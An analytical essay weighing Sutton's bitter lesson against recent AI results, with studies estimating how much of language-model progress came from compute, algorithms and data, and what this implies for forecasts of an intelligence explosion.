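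So the test depends on how OpenAI trained the models, and it has published little about that. The most useful detail is about the Erdős result, which OpenAI said came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through problems in many steps before answering. By the summer OpenAI had published ten such results, in fields from coding theory to group theory, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The models behind the autumn proofs probably came from the same line of development. If so, they learned both from human text, which Sutton distrusts, and from reward, which he recommends.

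The proofs are therefore compatible with the speech, but mostly because the speech rules out so little. Sutton's claim applies to models trained by supervised learning alone. Developers of leading LLMs stopped relying on that method alone years ago, and they now use such models mainly as a first stage in making others.

Sutton's claim that imitation lacks evaluation is also open to doubt. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, followed a day later. A Lean check of the finished proof therefore can't have guided the search. The models presumably had to separate promising ideas from bad ones themselves. Patel had pointed out in 2025 that models working on a maths problem will often identify an approach as wrong and start again. They may have learned to do this from rewards or from human text,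 which is full of corrections, referee reports and failed attempts. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much came from each. If a good part came from text, then imitation does supply some evaluation.

The proofs support Patel's side of the 2025 argument more than Sutton's. Models that began with human mathematics have proved things no human had proved, so their starting point has not yet confined them to what people know. This doesn't show that human text was the best starting point, and a mathematical counterpart to AlphaGo Zero might yet do better without it. But the proofs fit Sutton's 2019 essay rather well, since ten thousand agents trying ideas is search on a scale few people imagined when he wrote it.

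### Learning after training

Sutton had distinguished mathematics from the physical world well before these results. He told Patel in 2025 that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is like ordinary planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world "have to" be learned by experience. In the 2026 podcast he said that in Go we know how the moves work, and in mathematics Lean computes what each step does to the state of a proof. He said the hard part is learning a model of how the world responds and then planning with it.

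He then claimed that AI had no instances of this at all, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. MuZero is one, since it learned its own model of Go and chess and searched with it. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, immediately narrowed the claim to say that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself. A person planning a trip thinks about flights and cities and ignores the next millisecond, and Javed wants systems that find such useful units on their own.

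The two men's main complaint about LLMs is that the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once people start using them. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no amount of preparation can cover the part of it the agent will end up in, which they call the big world hypothesis. A new employee, for example, has to learn what a particular client likes and how the company works. Sequoia Capital's Sonya Huang objected that LLMs already keep memories of their users and can learn from context. Javed agreed that context can change a model's predictions, but thought its weights also have to change for it to acquire something new. He acknowledged that Cursor, which makes programming tools, updates its autocomplete model based on how people use it. But each update combines data from many users, so nobody can teach a personal copy something specific.

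One reason for the large batches is that a network can lose much of what it learned before if it adjusts all its weights to fit one new example, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers this "totally curable". He proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, which the network would also learn, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. His group's continual backpropagation algorithm addresses a related problem, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn. Ordinary training starts with random weights, whose variety helps the network learn, but that variety declines as training continues. The algorithm restores some of it by occasionally resetting a little-used unit to small random weights. Sutton presents this as the same process of variation and selection that he finds in science and evolution.

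Huang suggested that developers could get past the limits of human text by generating synthetic data. Sutton called that "a big mistake", because any program that generates data describes a tiny world compared with the real one. When Huang mentioned that self-driving car companies train successfully in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers had built the simulator and kept correcting it. His question is fair and consistent with the bitter lesson, since human labour is again the bottleneck. But that number may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering, and a car can learn to stay in its lane even if the simulator is wrong in many ways.

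In the 2025 interview, Sutton had told Patel that LLMs were "starting in the wrong place". On the podcast, Javed was more conciliatory about pretraining. He said that developers could do as much of it as they liked, and that the big disagreement was over stopping the learning afterwards. He did not think developers could simply add the new algorithms to an existing model, because a network has to learn from the beginning how to keep learning. But he was happy to apply them to a new foundation model, meaning a large model trained for general use. This brings the two camps much closer, since Patel also expects AI to need some form of continual learning.

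Sutton and Javed are now trying to build such a system. In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the game programmer John Carmack, and announced that he and Javed were founding Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". The lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that learns continually on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

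Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology, because the memory alone would probably use more power than that. Sutton reasons that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so the lab would need a design that works on 2,000 watts today, a little less than the computers in Brooks's self-driving car used. Even Sutton's alternative to the giant data centre therefore relies on computation becoming much more energy-efficient, at a pace that may not last as progress in chips slows.

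Javed also expects the new methods to perform worse than LLMs at first, and thinks the large companies are too committed to their products to accept that. Sutton made the same complaint in his essay about researchers who can't leave an approach that works. Outsiders would also learn very little from weak early results at Oak Lab, because even a method that will win in ten years can look like a failure early on.

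## How much progress is due to compute and how much to algorithms

Javed expects his methods to perform worse than LLMs at first. If they later overtake LLMs, that will be due partly to the added compute and partly to the people who thought of the methods. The same is true of the methods that won in Sutton's history, so their record doesn't establish that compute is the main driver of progress.

Researchers usually measure the contribution of algorithms by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If algorithm *A* reaches some level of performance with compute *C*, and a newer algorithm *A′* reaches the same level with *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*). KataGo, for example, had a gain of about 50 over ELF OpenGo. "Algorithm" here covers everything about training except the compute, including the network's design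 and how developers divide the compute budget between model size and data.

The gain *f* may depend on the budget *C*. An improvement is scale-independent if *f* is the same at every *C*, and scale-dependent if *f* grows with *C*.

### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which algorithms improve steadily over time to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. This adds up to a reduction of about 22,000-fold in the compute needed, during a period in which training compute grew roughly ten-million-fold.

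Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind that number. They undid one design choice at a time in a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most choices mattered little. A newer way of encoding word positions cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function cut it by 1.17. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from moving a step that rescales the numbers passing through the network.

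Even these figures overstate the total gain. Multiplying the separate results for four of the newer choices predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but undoing all four together made a 1.33-fold difference. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it.

They found a much larger gain in the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The researchers trained both kinds at a range of sizes and fitted the scaling-law formula to each. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers.

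Because of that small difference, an LSTM needs compute that grows as the 1.39th power of the transformer's (0.093 divided by 0.067) to reach the same loss. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. On the fitted curves, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

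Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Hoffmann's correction to the balance between model size and text multiplies that by 3.7, a factor that also grows with scale. The scale-independent improvements contribute a factor of only 2.6, and most of that is an estimate from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and 88% of it, measured in powers of ten, depends on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total could be as low as 20-fold.

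The reconstruction depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure is about five orders of magnitude beyond those experiments. When the researchers made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes Ho's estimate. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust, because it held in every variation they tried.

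That finding fits Sutton's argument, because the biggest algorithmic advance was a method that made better use of extra compute. But LSTMs are also a general learning method, so the progress came from inventing a better general method rather than from discarding handwritten knowledge.

### Dividing the credit

The gains from compute and algorithms multiply, so the simplest way to compare their shares is to count powers of ten. Compute grew by seven powers of ten and Ho estimates that algorithms added 4.3, which gives compute 62% of the total. If algorithms instead brought a 3,360-fold gain, or 3.5 powers of ten, compute alone accounts for about 66%. In that case, another 30% comes from algorithmic improvements whose value grew with compute, and about 4% from those that help equally at any scale.

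Compute's share is 96% if the 30% is credited to compute, and 66% if it is credited to algorithms. No further experiment can settle which should get the credit, because the gain required both. The transformer would have been a modest improvement without the added compute, and the added compute would have achieved much less without the transformer. Even the 4% credited to algorithms alone understates what they could do by themselves, since the transformer already had a severalfold advantage at the smallest budgets.

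The measured speed of algorithmic progress also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share one design and differ only in how much compute their developers use. The models' gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, because more compute widens the transformer's lead, but their gain over ordinary transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at a factor of 2. The comparison with LSTMs therefore shows rapid exponential progress even though nobody invents anything after the first model.

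The zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models have the same advantage at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers that found the advantage grows with scale, with estimates of 7-fold at 10²² FLOPs and 20-fold at 10²⁰. These estimates differ greatly, but if the advantage does grow with scale, even more of the historical gain depended on scale.

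### Higher scores and cheaper scores

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which isn't what most users care about. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) instead uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. It relates the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to their training compute, release date and developer.

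They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The top scorer in the earliest part of their data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 30% after a correction for guessing, and the top scorer in the last part was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 85%. According to their regression, the added compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the actual one, because GPT-4.5 was relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model.

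Meanwhile, the compute that major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold. These results are compatible because, although efficiency improved a great deal, compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, while techniques that spread across the whole industry produced a 7.5-fold gain. Better techniques therefore matter more for matching last year's score with less compute than for setting a record, which depends mostly on using more compute.

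Both headline figures are probably too high. At fivefold growth a year, a 5,000-fold increase takes more than five years, but Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 came out less than two years apart. Llama 2 must have used far less compute than the largest training runs of its day, or the outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute must be too high. Either would inflate compute's share. Compute was still the main factor when Mertens and colleagues excluded models with outside compute estimates.

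The 50-fold saving omits the compute used to train a larger model. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model at the end of that series, by cutting down this larger model and training the result to imitate the original, a technique called distillation.

The study also relies mainly on one exam, although a check on competition mathematics gave similar results. It excludes reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of general capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

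### Data as a third input

Better training data also lets a model reach the same performance with less compute, so most estimates count it as algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effect of better data from that of better model recipes. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained models with different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7.

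The improvement in data came largely from filtering. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were starting with scrapes of the whole internet and training a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. This is a small example of the bitter lesson, because a learned classifier replaced human judgment.

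Multiplied together, the two gains would be 44-fold, but the actual combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. So the two overlap considerably, even though Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent based on how the test scores add up.

They also caution that data quality may matter less in large models, which have room to absorb worse text, and that their runs were too small to show the benefit of many changes to the models. Much of that work kept huge training runs from crashing or running out of memory, which let developers use more compute. A comparison using a small, fixed amount of compute can't measure that benefit. Forethought mentions a paper claiming that, with enough compute, any filtering of the training data does harm.

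OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that uses the chips more fully, and 8 from better data. These are guesses, but reasonable ones, and no single factor dominates.

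Estimates for current frontier models are much more uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, lead author on the 22,000-fold estimate, now guesses that better algorithms and data together cut the compute needed for a given capability 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. His new estimate includes training after pretraining, which the older ones left out. He also accepts that his earlier method may have been badly biased, because it assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time.

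The table converts these estimates into shares, using powers of ten again and assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods and kinds of training.

| Estimate of gains from algorithms and data | Gain per year | Compute's share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small pretraining runs | 1.57× | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, to 2023 | 2.1× | 68% |
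| Ho and colleagues, to 2023 | 2.8× | 61% |
| Anson Ho in 2026, low end | 2× | 70% |
| Anson Ho in 2026, best guess | 10× | 41% |
| Anson Ho in 2026, high end | 50× | 29% |

By Ho's best guess, compute accounts for less than half of recent progress, which is in tension with Epoch AI's statement that scale is the dominant factor. Both can be true if much of the 10-fold gain depends on scale. Ho thinks some of it does, but he notes that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he considers better data the more likely explanation.

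### The lesson as a starting point for forecasts

Many forecasters treat the bitter lesson as a prior, a belief they hold before looking at the details of a case. This prior matters most in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and build successors that are better at it, so that progress keeps accelerating even without more chips.

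If algorithmic gains need scale, such an explosion is harder to start. If training compute stopped growing, progress would continue at 38% of its old rate by Ho's 2024 accounting. By Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, it would fall to about 4%, because existing scale-dependent improvements would also stop gaining value. Automated researchers would have to make up the difference with new ideas that work at the existing scale. They might also fail to recognise good ideas, since a method that performs very well at 10²⁷ FLOPs can look mediocre in a small test.

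The same reasoning applies to proposals to limit AI by treaty. Forethought discusses one that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOPs. If efficiency improves threefold a year regardless of scale, after five years a run at the cap would achieve what takes 243 times as much compute today, so the treaty would also have to restrict research. The cap alone would limit AI for longer if most improvements depend on scale.

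But Forethought points out that scale-dependence can also make an explosion more likely. Larger compute budgets may allow kinds of improvement that nobody could have noticed at smaller ones, so past gains at fixed compute are a poor guide to the gains available with much more compute. If an explosion began after another few years of growth in compute, more improvements would be available.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated the feedback loop many times with different assumptions, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. The rate of efficiency progress was the biggest source of uncertainty. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. However, the model includes only the compute that runs the automated researchers. It omits limits on training and experiments,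 where scale-dependence would do the most to prevent an explosion.

Byrnes accepts that compute mattered more than algorithms in LLMs and still expects a sudden takeoff. He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and Hoffmann's correction, have increased efficiency by perhaps a factor of 10. He takes this as weak evidence that researchers get close to the efficiency limit of any given approach quite quickly. He also expects LLMs to be replaced by a new approach that could reach general intelligence with very little compute and no human training data. If both expectations are right, researchers would soon make the new approach efficient, and a shortage of chips would hardly slow them down. We can't learn from the history of LLMs whether such an approach exists, so this argument depends almost entirely on Byrnes's views about intelligence.

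The strongest opposing evidence comes from a company already using AI for its research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

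Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if compute grew no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Researchers' own work would have to speed up even more, perhaps tenfold by now, because they also need compute for experiments. Anthropic's staff put their speedup at about 12-fold.

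The required acceleration depends on the shares worked out above. If software normally supplies a fraction *s* of progress, software progress must be 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the total rate. That is 3 times as fast if the share is one half, and 3.6 times if it is the 38% that follows from Ho's 2024 estimate. But if only the 4% of gains that don't depend on scale could speed up, they would have to come 26 times as fast, which is hard to believe. If METR is right, today's software gains must differ from those of 2012–2023, and there are good reasons to think they do. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which Gundlach and colleagues did not study. Much of the rest has come from data, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that automated researchers could do a lot of that work by training on different data and seeing what helps.

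The transformer's steeper curve supports Sutton's historical generalisation, but it is not clear that compute drove most of the progress, since plausible estimates of its share now run from under a third to over three quarters. The finding that efficiency gains depend on scale is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume the gains would continue at a fixed rate without new chips. It is a weaker reason to rule out an intelligence explosion, because the evidence comes from tiny models and from innovations at least four years old, while METR studied a leading company this autumn. Anthropic had METR withhold most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speedup would remain if training compute stopped growing.

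The lesson does not clearly favour the slower outcome either. Automated researchers that try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work are doing a search, with computation in place of scarce experts. If Sutton's pattern extends to AI research, this approach should eventually beat human researchers who rely on their own judgement.
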